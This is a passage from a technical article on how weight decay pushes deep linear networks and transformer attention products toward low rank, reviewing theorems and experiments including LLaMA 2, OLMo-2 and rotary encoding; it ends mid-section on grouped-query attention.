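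The penalty, not depth alone, creates this problem. *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) proved that without a penalty, every local minimum of a deep linear network with squared error is a global minimum if the input and target matrices have full row rank. Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, found that weight decay can create bad minima at zero in networks with more than one hidden layer, and that networks with one hidden layer behave differently. They conclude that common initialisation methods do not solve the problem in general.

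Chen and colleagues worked out the whole loss landscape for squared error. With two matrices, every stationary point is either a global minimum or a strict saddle, a point from which the loss curves downwards in some direction, so gradient descent almost always escapes it. With three or more, a network can also settle at a local minimum that keeps only the strongest few directions. For example, if λ = 0.1 and the targets are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, four targets are above 0.312, the level at which a nonzero local minimum appears. A wide enough three-matrix network therefore has five local minima, which keep the top zero, one, two, three or four targets, and only the one that keeps four is global.

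Keeping the 0.8 target without the 1.0 target is not among the five. That point is a strict saddle, because the network can rotate its existing direction towards the stronger target without raising the penalty. So under these assumptions, a network that loses its strongest direction can regain it by giving up a weaker one, but it cannot recover the original number of directions.

These extra minima also make a feature's absence weak evidence that it would be of little use. With two matrices and a spare hidden unit, the loss gradient on a direction missing at a minimum is at most λ, so adding that direction could not reduce the loss by much. In the three-matrix example, a network that has kept only the 1.0 target still has a gradient of 0.8 on the next target, eight times λ.

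### When the best solution is unique, and when it is zero

Kamber and Parhi proved that, with squared error and wide enough layers, the penalised loss has a single best end-to-end matrix W for almost every target, even though the penalty is non-convex. The exceptions are targets with a singular value exactly on the cut-off, where zero and the jump height give the same loss. Such targets have measure zero, so a random matrix with continuously distributed entries has probability zero of being one. The factors are still not unique, since rotations between neighbouring layers cancel, but each factor has the same Frobenius norm in every best solution.

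The best W is zero once λ is high enough for the cut-off to exceed the largest target. If that target is 1, the threshold is λ = 1 for two matrices, 0.40 for three, 0.27 for four and 0.10 for ten. A penalty strength that suits a shallow network can therefore make the best W zero in a deep one.

Kamber and Parhi tested the threshold by running 5,000 steps of gradient descent on a random 25 × 30 matrix with three factors and a random 50 × 50 matrix with four. The product collapsed to zero when λ passed the predicted value. However, they searched exhaustively over training settings at each λ, because a single run could have ended at another minimum. Uniqueness applies only to the best solution, so two ordinary training runs can still end with different ranks.

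### One-way jumps in rank

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a random part of the data at each step, and the resulting noise can move a network out of a local minimum. Wang and Jacot (2024) proved in *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs* that in deep linear networks this noise can move the network from a higher-rank minimum to a lower-rank one, but not back.

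They studied matrix completion, the task of filling in a partly known table, with SGD sampling one known entry at a time. For each r, they defined a region of nearly balanced factors with rank approximately r or less. If the learning rate is small enough, SGD never leaves the region once inside. If r is at least 1, SGD also eventually enters the region from any starting point.

SGD does not return to a higher rank for the same reason that zero is a local minimum. When a singular value is tiny, the loss can change it only very slowly, whichever entry SGD samples, while weight decay shrinks it at a steady rate. To show that SGD can reach a lower rank, Wang and Jacot consider a long run of steps in which it happens to sample only entries from the same r columns. The weights that serve only the other columns then decay almost to zero. Gradient noise persists at a penalised minimum because the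 gradients from individual entries still differ from their average. Without a penalty, a network that fits every entry exactly has no gradient noise.

Their experiment used a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, ?) and (ε, 1). Filling the gap with 1/ε gives rank 1, and any other value gives rank 2. With ε = 0.25, they trained a linear network of three weight matrices, with hidden layers 100 units wide, at a high learning rate and a high λ. At various steps they copied the network and finished training the copy with both values low, so that it could fit the known entries. The second singular value collapsed at around step 2,000, and only copies taken after the collapse recovered the missing entry, 1/ε = 4.

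The jump did not lower the penalty. The rank-1 matrix has a single singular value of 4.25, so its sum of σ^(2/3) is 2.62. Filling the gap with 0 instead gives singular values of 1.13 and 0.88, and the sum is 2.01. So among matrices that fit the known entries, the L2 penalty for three factors is lower for a rank-2 matrix here, yet SGD still moved to rank 1. This agrees with Wang and Jacot's conclusion that rank, not the height of the loss, determines where SGD can go.

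With ε = 0.1, all five of their four-matrix networks jumped within 5,000 steps, and none of their five three-matrix networks did. The theorem doesn't explain this difference, since its conditions become more demanding with depth. It doesn't explain the speed of the jumps either. At the settings of the first experiment, a weight needs about 56 steps of pure decay to shrink tenfold. Two of the three known entries are in the first column, so the chance of sampling only that column for 56 steps is about one in seven billion, and the jumps must have happened without such an extreme run of samples.

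Wang and Jacot acknowledge that the waiting time in their proof can be extremely long. They also note that in practice people shuffle the data and go through all of it in each pass, which rules out long runs without a given entry. If SGD ran forever, the rank would fall to 1 or 0 even when fitting the data requires a higher rank, so the jumps help only if training stops before the rank falls too far.

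### Low rank without any penalty

Deep linear networks also tend towards low rank with no weight decay at all, for a different reason. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, derived how fast each singular value changes when training takes very small steps from balanced factors. Let g be the rate at which the loss falls as σ increases. Without a penalty, σ changes at the rate Lσ^(2 − 2/L)g. An L2 penalty adds one more term:

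rate of change of σ = Lσ^(2 − 2/L)g − Lλσ.

The first term slows the growth of small singular values. If two directions have the same g but singular values of 1 and 0.01, the smaller one grows 100 times more slowly with two matrices and about 460 times more slowly with three. With a single matrix, both would grow at the same rate. A deep network that starts from tiny weights therefore learns a few directions almost completely before the others have begun to grow.

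But the first term only delays a direction's growth. With whitened inputs and no penalty, a direction with a target of 0.2 eventually reaches 0.2, and the final matrix has full rank. The rank stays low only if the network fits the data before the weaker directions have grown, which can happen in matrix completion because many matrices fit the known entries. The second term removes directions that the data support too weakly, however long training lasts. It lowers the rank during training, whereas small initial weights make the rank rise step by step.

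Arora and colleagues tested the effect without the penalty on random 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. With few known entries, three or four factors recovered the matrix much more accurately than two. At every depth, gradient descent found a solution with a lower effective rank but a higher nuclear norm than the minimum-nuclear-norm matrix that fitted those entries. With many known entries, all the methods gave the same solution.

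Unpenalised training with L factors does not always minimise the Schatten-2/L penalty. Arora and colleagues constructed a task in which gradient descent on three or more factors, starting from a very small multiple of the identity, ends at a matrix with singular values (1, 1, 0, ..., 0), assuming that it converges to an exact fit. Other matrices fit equally well, including one with singular values (1.5, 0.5, 0, ..., 0). For three factors, the sum of σ^(2/3) is 2 for the first matrix and 1.94 for the second, so an L2 penalty favours the second.

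In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, Razin and Cohen (2020) found a case where the two effects oppose each other. The task is to complete the matrix with rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), where x is unknown. Its determinant is −1 for every x, so its two singular values multiply to 1. At x = 0 they are 1 and 1, which minimises every Schatten penalty. At x = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.099, so the matrix is much closer to rank 1. Among the exact fits, an L2 penalty on the factors therefore favours x = 0 at any depth.

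Razin and Cohen proved that, for at least half of random starting points, reducing the loss to zero without a penalty sends x to infinity. The rate formula helps explain why. A singular value changes more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never reaches zero in finite time, and the determinant never changes sign. A network that starts with a positive determinant therefore cannot reach an exact fit, which has determinant −1, and can only approach one by making x larger and larger. As x grows, every norm of the matrix grows without limit while its effective rank falls towards 1.

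Low rank at the end of training is therefore not enough to show that weight decay caused it. Separating the two effects requires a comparison run with λ = 0 and the same initial weights.

### A fast clock and a slow clock in grokking

The slow shrinkage of weak directions may help explain grokking, in which a network reaches nearly perfect accuracy on its training data early but does well on new data only much later. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory*, describe grokking as two processes, fitting the training labels and simplifying the end-to-end matrix, that run at different speeds. They measure the simplification through the Schatten-2/L penalty.

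For the fast clock, they assume that once the network classifies the training data correctly, the lead of the right class's score over the others grows at a steady rate. The training loss then falls exponentially, so each further tenfold reduction takes the same extra time. For the slow clock, they assume that late in training the steepness of the penalised loss is proportional to a power θ of the gap between that loss and its final value, with θ between 1/2 and 1. The gap then shrinks as a power of time. With θ = 3/4, for example, it shrinks a hundredfold when the training time grows tenfold.

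Both rates follow from assumptions that Tan and colleagues make about late training, but the two assumptions cannot both hold forever. Steadily growing scores require W to grow without limit, while the slow timescale requires W to settle near a finite matrix. The account makes sense if it describes two successive phases and the training loss stops falling at a level that λ determines.

A second difficulty is that their slow-clock analysis applies gradient descent to W directly, where the penalty's pull on a singular value grows without limit as the value approaches zero. Weight decay acts on the factors, and its term in their rate formula is the milder Lλσ, which removes a fixed fraction of σ per step. With three matrices, λ = 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.01, a direction the data don't support needs about 150,000 steps to shrink to a hundredth of its size. A small λ is therefore enough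 to delay simplification, without any assumption about θ.

Tan and colleagues extend the argument to ReLU networks only for periods in which each hidden unit stays on or off for each training example. During such a period the network is linear on each example, but the linear map can differ between examples, so no single product of matrices describes the whole network.

The experiments used ReLU networks trained on addition modulo 113 with weight decay between 0.6 and 1.0. The stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value, fell late in training, which fits the two-clock account. But all the reported runs used strong weight decay, so we can't tell from them how much of the fall the penalty caused.

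## Attention layers in small transformers

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the two-matrix result to attention. Each head contains a QK and an OV product, so a model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 288 products. Once the factors balance, the L2 penalty on the attention weights equals λ times the sum of the nuclear norms of these products.

Their theorem on local minima, in which the inner dimension k is now the head size, follows from the earlier bound that the L2 penalty is at least λ times the nuclear norm, with equality for balanced factors. Suppose W is a local minimum of the nuclear-norm loss, and A and B are balanced factors of W. If a small change to A and B lowered the L2-penalised loss, their new product would be a matrix near W with a lower nuclear-norm loss, which is a contradiction. Conversely, suppose A and B are a local minimum of the L2-penalised loss. If some matrix of rank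 k or less near W = ABᵀ had a lower nuclear-norm loss, it would have balanced factors close to A and B with a lower L2-penalised loss, which is also a contradiction.

Wang and Jacot earlier proved a related theorem for matrix completion, without the limit on the rank. The attention version assumes nothing about the data and requires only that the loss be differentiable. The rest of the network can train at the same time, because its weights affect only how the loss depends on W.

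### Which tokens a head selects

In the QK product, the nuclear norm can change how a head treats combinations of tokens that never occurred in training. Tarzanagh and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Support Vector Machines*, studied a single attention layer that classifies sequences. The classifier takes the dot product of the layer's output with a fixed vector, so in each sequence one token is the best to attend to. The loss falls as that token's share of the attention grows. Softmax never gives any token all of the attention, so larger weights can always lower the loss further. Training therefore never settles on finite weights, and the question is in which direction they grow.

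For each sequence with query z, the direction W has to give the best token x* a higher score than every other token x:

(x* − x)ᵀWz ≥ 1.

Many matrices satisfy these conditions. Tarzanagh and colleagues proved that a layer which stores W as a single matrix ends up with the one with the smallest Frobenius norm. A layer that stores W as KQᵀ, with separate key and query matrices, ends up with the one with the smallest nuclear norm. Choosing the smallest matrix that separates the tokens is equivalent to maximising the margin between them, as a support vector machine does.

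Suppose, for example, that tokens can have one of two features and queries are of two types, so that W is a 2 × 2 matrix of scores with a row for each feature and a column for each query type. Three of the four combinations occur in training, and each needs a score of at least 1. The matrix with the smallest Frobenius norm has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), rank 2 and a nuclear norm of √5, or about 2.24. Changing the 0 to a 1 reduces the rank to 1 and the nuclear norm to 2, its minimum. Weight decay penalises the Frobenius norm in a layer with one matrix and the nuclear norm in a layer with two, so the first layer gives the unseen combination a score of 0 and the second gives it the same score as the others. This is the same problem as filling in missing film ratings by matrix completion, and the low-rank solution helps only if the missing combination follows the same pattern as the other three.

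The theorem describes an idealised form of training that minimises the loss under a limit on the size of the weights, as that limit grows without bound. The nuclear norm appears because limiting the squared weights of K and Q amounts to limiting the nuclear norm of their product. Gradient descent can behave differently, and with a single matrix it can settle on a token that is better only than its closest competitors and never find the best one. In random problems with five sequences of five tokens, the share of runs that found the best tokens rose towards 100% as the token vectors got longer. Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2024) identified types of data for which gradient descent on a single matrix provably succeeds from any starting point.

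Tarzanagh and colleagues left gradient descent on separate K and Q as an open problem. In *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024) confirmed the nuclear-norm result for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, but only under strict conditions. K and Q must start out diagonal or aligned with the data, and in the aligned case the best tokens of different sequences must be at right angles. The authors also assume that the direction of W converges and that the inner dimension is at least as large as that of the token vectors. Real heads are much narrower.

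The analysis used no weight decay on the key or query matrices (K and Q), so attention layers, like deep linear networks, can tend towards low rank without it.

### How fast the factors balance

Large models usually stop training long before they reach a minimum, so a theorem about minima might not apply to them. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore also worked out how quickly the L2 penalty turns into a nuclear norm. Let G again be the direction in which the loss falls fastest as W changes. Under gradient flow with an L2 penalty,

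rate of change of A = GB − λA,
rate of change of B = GᵀA − λB.

The product rule then gives

rate of change of AᵀA = AᵀGB + BᵀGᵀA − 2λAᵀA,
rate of change of BᵀB = AᵀGB + BᵀGᵀA − 2λBᵀB.

The terms with G are the same in both lines, so they cancel in the difference:

AᵀA − BᵀB at time t = e^(−2λt) × (AᵀA − BᵀB at the start).

This difference, called the imbalance, shrinks at a rate that does not depend on the loss or the rest of the network. Without a penalty, it stays constant.

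Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate η, so the imbalance falls to about 37% of its value every 1/(2ηλ) steps. With η = 0.0006 and λ = 0.1, this takes roughly 8,300 steps. The language models that Kobayashi and colleagues trained had a peak learning rate of 0.001, at which the same fall takes 5,000 steps. Their batch size and sequence length imply a run of about 103,000 steps. The learning rate climbs for the first 8,000 and then falls to a tenth of its peak. Under this formula, the imbalance would shrink by a factor of about 80,000 over the whole run at λ = 0.1, but almost a third of it would remain at λ = 0.01.

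Kobayashi and colleagues also bounded the gap between ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) and ‖ABᵀ‖∗ by a multiple of the square root of the imbalance. The gap therefore shrinks to zero exponentially too, if the weights stay bounded. Under gradient flow, the weights stay bounded for any loss with a lower bound, which includes the usual losses. With a loss that has no lower bound, such as −‖ABᵀ‖², the weights can grow forever despite the penalty.

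Factors can become balanced well before their product becomes low-rank. For two balanced factors, the rate formula for deep linear networks reduces to 2σ(g − λ), where g is again the rate at which the loss falls as σ increases. If the data don't support a direction, g is 0 and the direction shrinks as fast as the imbalance. If g is 90% of λ, the direction shrinks ten times more slowly. A model can therefore finish training with balanced factors and many directions that longer training would have removed.

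Until the factors balance, their product behaves partly like a single matrix. Suppose the factors contribute a and b to one direction, so that σ = ab, and let D = a² − b² be the imbalance. Without a penalty, σ grows at the rate g(a² + b²) = g√(D² + 4σ²). When σ is small compared with D, this rate barely depends on σ, as with a single weight. When σ is large compared with D, the rate is about 2gσ, which favours low rank, as in deep linear networks.

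In *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow*, Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2025) describe this as a gradual shift from favouring a small Frobenius norm to favouring a small nuclear norm. Their analysis of attention keeps the value matrix fixed and assumes that the factors align with the data. Weight decay causes the shift by shrinking D. Without a penalty D stays constant, so the preference for a small nuclear norm remains after weight decay is turned off.

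They tested this on a pretrained Vision Transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, for 300 passes through the data and turned weight decay off after 150. For the QK products, they tracked the nuclear norm divided by the Frobenius norm, which is 1 for a rank-1 matrix and 8 for a matrix with 64 equal singular values. Stronger decay lowered this ratio. In some cases, turning decay off midway improved validation accuracy by more than 1% over constant decay at a similar ratio.

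### What changes under AdamW

The formula for the imbalance is only a rough guide under AdamW. Adam divides each entry of the gradients GB and GᵀA by that entry's typical size, so the terms with G no longer cancel. Weight decay still multiplies the existing imbalance by (1 − ηλ)² at each step, but the gradient steps can create new imbalance.

Kobayashi and colleagues analysed a simplified AdamW with decoupled weight decay, random noise and momentum (a running average of past gradients). In this version, the imbalance shrinks exponentially to a floor that depends on the noise and the size of the gradients, but it omits the division by gradient size, which is the main difference between Adam and gradient descent with momentum.

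An appendix to their paper compares the end points of AdamW with those of an L2 penalty. It assumes that training converges and that the gradients stop varying from step to step. A weight w with gradient g then satisfies

λw = −g/(|g| + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If λ|w| is far below 1, this reduces to ελw ≈ −g, the condition for a stationary point with an L2 penalty of strength ελ. They checked this on a problem with two adjustable numbers, where AdamW and Adam with the matching L2 penalty ended at the same point. When they stored each number as a product of two others, both optimisers instead found the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, as the theory predicts.

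The assumption is hard to meet in a language model, since λ|w| is small only when the gradient is much smaller than ε. Kobayashi and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁸ in their language models, so at λ = 0.1 the matching L2 penalty would have a strength of 10⁻⁹, too weak to have much effect on the rank.

In practice, gradients vary because each batch contains different text. This noise can keep Adam's divisors well above ε, which makes the equivalent L2 penalty far stronger than 10⁻⁹, but it also keeps the weights away from zero. A weight with purely random gradients moves by about η per step in a random direction, and decay balances this movement when the weight's typical size reaches √(η/2λ). For η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, that is about 0.07, while most weights in these language models started at a typical size of 0.02. Under AdamW, directions that the data don't support may therefore settle at a noise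 level above zero, and stronger decay lowers that level.

### Rank in trained models

The smallest transformer that Kobayashi and colleagues trained had two attention layers with nothing between them. In its task, associative recall, the model reads 20 pairs of tokens, then sees the first token of one pair again and has to name its partner. The researchers replaced 5% of the labels with random ones. They trained with AdamW on 128 sequences per step, varying weight decay in the attention layers and keeping it at 0.1 elsewhere.

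Stronger decay gave lower rank in both the QK and the OV product. The imbalance between the factors shrank towards zero in every run with decay, and faster when decay was stronger. As it shrank, the L2 penalty approached the nuclear norm. So in this small model, AdamW balanced the factors much as gradient flow would, even though the proof does not cover AdamW.

Kobayashi and colleagues trained the 125-million-parameter language models on 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection. The models had 12 layers, each with 12 heads of 64 dimensions. In all three layers they plotted, the rank of both products again fell as weight decay on the attention layers increased. A decay of 0.1, the value reported for GPT-3 and LLaMA, gave a noticeably lower rank than no decay. However, Han and colleagues later found that this default left attention products near full rank in larger models.

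To see whether the lower rank mattered, they varied decay separately in the attention layers and in the MLPs, which sit between the attention layers and do have an activation function. The table gives perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 12 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

| MLP decay | Attention decay 0 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
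|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 12.01 | 11.98 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.01 | 11.94 | 11.95 | 11.94 | 11.89 | 11.97 |
| 0.025 | 11.89 | 11.90 | 11.90 | 11.80 | 11.92 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.71 | 11.68 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.65 | 11.62 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

An attention decay of 0.1 was best in all five rows, but it improved on no attention decay by only 0.05 to 0.11, less than 1%. The standard errors go up to 0.05, so some of these differences could be chance on their own, but the consistent pattern across rows is more convincing. Raising MLP decay from 0 to 0.25 had a much larger effect, between 0.36 and 0.44. Since 0.25 was the highest value tested, the best setting may be higher.

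According to the paper's abstract, low rank in attention can damage language models. The effects in the table are milder. Some attention decay helps slightly, and 0.25 is a little worse than 0.1. The table also can't show that rank was responsible, because weight decay also changes the size of the weights, and therefore how much each training step alters the model.

Kobayashi and colleagues also trained a Vision Transformer on ImageNet, using a published 24-hour recipe. The rank of both products, averaged over all heads and layers, again fell as attention decay rose. Since only attention decay differed between runs, and some runs had none, these experiments are good evidence that decay lowered the rank. They don't show how much of the fall came from the nuclear-norm threshold and how much from a lower noise level.

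### What balanced weights in LLaMA 2 show

Retraining a large model with different decay settings would have taken too much compute, so Kobayashi and colleagues examined the trained weights of Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model, LLaMA 2. For the first head of each layer, they compared the squared length of each row of W_Q with that of the matching row of W_K, and did the same for the rows of W_V and the columns of W_O. Most pairs were nearly equal. Across all heads, half the sum of squared weights nearly equalled the nuclear norm of the product. A pretrained Vision Transformer gave similar results.

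The paper presents this match as evidence that weight decay also affected rank when these models were trained. The match shows that an L2 penalty on these weights would equal λ times the nuclear norm. But any matrix can be written as a product of balanced factors, whatever its rank, so a head with 128 equal singular values can pass this test as well as a head with only one nonzero singular value.

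Random weights would also nearly pass a test of whether the nuclear norm of the QK product equals half the sum of squared weights. In LLaMA 2 7B, token vectors have 4,096 dimensions and heads have 128. If W_Q and W_K start as independent random numbers with the same spread, the squared length of each row is a sum of 4,096 squares, which typically differs from the average by only about 2%, and the rows are almost perpendicular to one another. The two quantities in the test are therefore within about 1% of each other before any training, even though the product has the maximum possible rank, 128. Under gradient flow without weight decay, the small initial imbalance between the factors would stay constant as the weights grew, so they could also look balanced at the end of training.

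The OV product is a better test of balance than the QK product if its two factors start at different scales. In Kobayashi and colleagues' own language models, W_O started at about a seventh of the scale of W_V, so any balance between them had to come from training. The OV product also avoids the position-dependent rotation that LLaMA 2 applies between W_Q and W_K. But even for the OV product, matching norms are not evidence about rank. Testing whether weight decay lowers rank requires measuring the singular values in models trained with different amounts of it.

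## Language models of up to four billion parameters

Han and colleagues trained language models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay and measured the singular values of the QK and OV products in their attention layers. The usual decay of 0.1 left both products close to full rank. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the QK product but barely changed that of the OV product.

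The study covers five groups of models, all trained with AdamW. Three groups use the Llama-2 architecture, with 0.5, 1 and 4 billion parameters, and are trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which gives roughly the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. The other two use OLMo-2-1B, an open model design with 1.5 billion parameters despite its name, trained on 20 and 140 tokens per parameter. The two smaller Llama-2 models were trained with ten weight decay values from 0 to 10, and OLMo-2 at 20 tokens per parameter with eleven from 0 to 1. The 4-billion-parameter Llama-2 and OLMo-2 at 140 tokens per parameter needed the most compute and had three or four values each.

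### Rank in the trained models

In OLMo-2 at 20 tokens per parameter, the pseudo-rank of both products fell steadily as decay increased, but that of the QK product fell much further. At a decay of 1.0, a typical head used roughly 60 of its 128 dimensions to determine where to attend, but still copied information along nearly all of them. The contrast was sharper in the Llama-2 models, where the rank of the OV product hardly changed up to a decay of 1.0. Above that, it collapsed and the models' performance dropped sharply.

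These results seem to conflict with those of Kobayashi and colleagues, who saw a clear fall in rank at a weight decay of 0.1. The two studies use the same formula for pseudo-rank, but the dimension used to normalise it could still matter. An OLMo-2 product is a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix with at most 128 non-zero singular values. Dividing by 2,048 would cap the pseudo-rank at about 6%, so "near full rank" makes sense only relative to the head size of 128. With 128 as the divisor, a product with 128 equal singular values has a pseudo-rank of 0.95, because it takes 122 of them to reach 95% of the sum.

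A more likely reason for the difference is that a decay of λ = 0.1 removes much less of the random starting weights in one study than in the other. Decay alone leaves a fraction of about e^(−λS) of those weights, where S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. The published settings are enough to calculate S.

| Run | Steps | S | Starting weights left at λ = 0.1 | At λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
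| Kobayashi and colleagues, 125M | 103,000 | 56 | 0.4% | not tested |
| Llama-2-0.5B | 9,500 | 1.3 | 88% | 27% |
| Llama-2-1B | 19,000 | 2.1 | 81% | 12% |
| Llama-2-4B | 38,000 | 3.1 | 73% | 4% |
| OLMo-2-1B, 20 tokens per parameter | 14,300 | 3.1 | 73% | 4% |

Random weights have full rank, so a model that retains 73% of them will tend to have high rank whatever it has learned. By this measure, a decay of 0.1 in the 2024 experiment corresponds to about 1.8 in OLMo-2, which is beyond the range Han and colleagues tested. Balancing would also be slow in OLMo-2. Under the gradient-flow formula, 54% of the initial imbalance between two factors would remain with a decay of 0.1, compared with almost none in the 2024 models.

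But training time can't be the whole explanation. Han and colleagues also found that the attention products were still near full rank in the released version of OLMo-2-1B, which had trained on about 144 times as much text as their shorter run. Almost nothing of the starting weights should remain after such a long run. Perhaps the data support nearly all the directions, or the noise in Adam's steps keeps restoring the ones that weight decay shrinks.

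At a weight decay of 0.1, the 140-token models generally had lower rank than the models from either the shorter run or the much longer one. Han and colleagues suspect that the learning-rate schedule caused this. The 140-token runs held the learning rate constant before lowering it, whereas the other two lowered it gradually along a cosine curve.

### Pretraining loss and fine-tuning

The study mainly examines fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model is trained further on a particular task. Han and colleagues fine-tuned their models on six sets of problems in subjects such as mathematics and medicine that require written-out reasoning. They also used five tests of language understanding and common sense, and one task in which the model learns to avoid harmful answers. Models pretrained with a decay above 0.1 did better across these tasks. For the reasoning problems, the decay that gave the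 best results was usually higher than the one that gave the lowest pretraining loss.

| Model | Decay with lowest pretraining loss | Best decay after fine-tuning on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-0.5B | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-1B | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2-4B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B, 20 tokens | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B, 140 tokens | 0.1 | 0.3 |

For Llama-2-4B and OLMo-2 at 20 tokens, 1.0 was the highest value tested, so their true optimum could be higher.

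The trade-off is clearest in the 140-token group. Its validation losses after pretraining were 2.6088, 2.6208 and 2.7064 at decays of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, or perplexities of about 13.6, 13.7 and 15.0. The two models with higher decay still did noticeably better on the reasoning problems after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the three models averaged 61%, 60% and 56% on the five language and common-sense tests. The drop of five percentage points between decays of 0.1 and 1.0 suggests that decay can affect performance at that stage, although Han and colleagues conclude that it does not seem to.

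The fine-tuning gains also held across other settings. OLMo-2 was pretrained at three learning rates, and in a separate test 216 models were fine-tuned with different learning rates, batch sizes and decays. Pretraining decay was the manipulated variable, so these results are good evidence that it affects how well a model learns later. The comparison at 140 tokens is a little weaker because the model with a decay of 0.1 came from an earlier project.

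It is much less clear that low rank causes the gains. Decay also shrinks the MLPs, which mattered more for the loss in the 2024 experiments, and changes how far each training step moves the weights relative to their size. Han and colleagues found that as rank fell, the gap between training and validation loss also narrowed, and simple classifiers extracted information from the models' activations more accurately. They acknowledge that all these explanations are correlational. The Llama-2 results also count against a simple link, because the OV rank hardly changed over the range where fine-tuning improved and fell only when performance did too.

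A more direct test would be to vary weight decay only in the attention layers before fine-tuning. Another would be to remove the smallest singular values from a model trained with low decay and check whether it then learns new tasks better.

The classifiers, known as linear probes, do give some evidence about features. Each one predicts a property of a text from a weighted sum of the activations at the text's last token. One probe predicted whether a film review was positive, and another predicted which of four topics a news article was about. Accuracy tended to rise with weight decay at every layer. But a penalty on weak directions should leave common, broad properties like sentiment and topic intact, so probes for rare properties would be a better test of what decay removes.

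### Differences between architectures

The models differ in architecture as well as in strength of decay, and the architecture affects whether the theorem applies. The identity between the L2 penalty and the nuclear norm assumes that the loss depends on two factors only through their product, and that each product has its own pair of factors. Many current models break one or both assumptions.

| | 125M model from 2024 | Llama-2 models | OLMo-2-1B |
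|---|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | added to token vectors | rotary | rotary |
| Query heads per key head | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Normalised queries and keys | no | no | yes |

The identity holds exactly for both the QK and OV products in every head of the 2024 model. The QK product needs a new calculation in the other two models, and the OV product also needs one in Llama-2.

### Rotary encoding penalises pairs of dimensions

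Rotary position encoding groups a head's dimensions into pairs, which makes 64 pairs in a head of 128 dimensions. It rotates each pair of the query and the key by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a speed that differs from pair to pair. When the model takes the dot product, the two angles subtract. The score becomes

xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ R W_K xⱼ,

where the rotation R depends only on the distance between the two tokens.

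Without R, a network could replace W_Q with MW_Q and W_K with (Mᵀ)⁻¹W_K for any invertible matrix M, and every score would stay the same. The smallest L2 penalty among these equivalent pairs is the nuclear norm of their product. With R in between, M cancels only if it commutes with the rotations for every distance. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) proved in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that, apart from exceptional weights and reordering the heads, the only freedom left on the query–key side is to rotate and rescale each pair of dimensions separately. R does not affect the OV product, whose factors can still be transformed by any invertible matrix.

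This is enough to calculate the new penalty. Let Q_p and K_p be the two rows of W_Q and W_K that belong to pair p. Rotating them doesn't change their norms, so the only useful change is to multiply Q_p by some number and divide K_p by it. As with the number 6 stored as a product, the cheapest choice makes the two norms equal, and the total penalty is

λ Σ ‖Q_p‖ ‖K_p‖, summed over the pairs.

The nuclear norm of W_QᵀW_K is only a lower bound on this sum, and therefore on the penalty for the QK product. For each pair, ‖Q_pᵀK_p‖∗ ≤ ‖Q_p‖ ‖K_p‖, and the nuclear norm of a sum of matrices is at most the sum of their nuclear norms.

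The gap between the weight decay penalty and the nuclear norm penalty can be large. Take a head with a single pair of dimensions, where W_Q is diagonal with entries 3 and 1, and W_K is diagonal with entries 1 and 3. Their product is three times the identity matrix, which has a nuclear norm of 6. The weight decay penalty on these factors is 10λ, but setting both factors to √3 times the identity would give the same product with a penalty of 6λ. Without rotary encoding, training could make this replacement without changing the attention scores. With rotary encoding, the original and replacement factors give the same scores only at distance zero. At a distance where R is a quarter turn, the original factors give a score matrix with singular values 9 and 1, while the replacements give 3 and 3, so keeping the original scores requires the higher penalty.

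With rotary position embeddings, the singular values of W_QᵀW_K describe a head's attention scores only when there is no relative rotation, as when a token attends to itself. At other distances, the same head can have different singular values.

The penalty can still switch off weak parts of a head, but now it does so pair by pair. When a pair's weights are all tiny, the gain from using the pair and the penalty both grow with the square of the weights' size, so the pair grows only if the gain is larger. This is the same type of threshold as for a singular direction. A pair near the threshold shrinks as a unit, which reduces the head's use of that pair's rotation speed. Within a pair, the penalty does not push the weights towards using one direction instead of two.

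Balancing is also only partial with rotary encoding. Without it, full balance in a head of 128 dimensions requires 8,256 conditions, one for each distinct entry of the symmetric imbalance matrix. Rotary encoding leaves only 64, which require Q_p and K_p to have equal norms for each pair p. The rotations that rotary encoding still allows add no conditions. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (Nguyen and Montúfar, 2026) shows why, using a two-layer linear network with 2 × 2 matrices. The network's factors can change in four independent ways without changing its output, but gradient flow conserves only three quantities, because none corresponds to the rotation. Under an L2 penalty, each of the 64 differences in squared norm shrinks exponentially in gradient flow, as the full imbalance did.

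### Shared keys favour features that several heads use

Each Llama-2 model in the study has 32 query heads but only four key heads and four value heads, so eight query heads share each set of keys and values. This arrangement, called grouped-query attention, saves memory when the model generates text.

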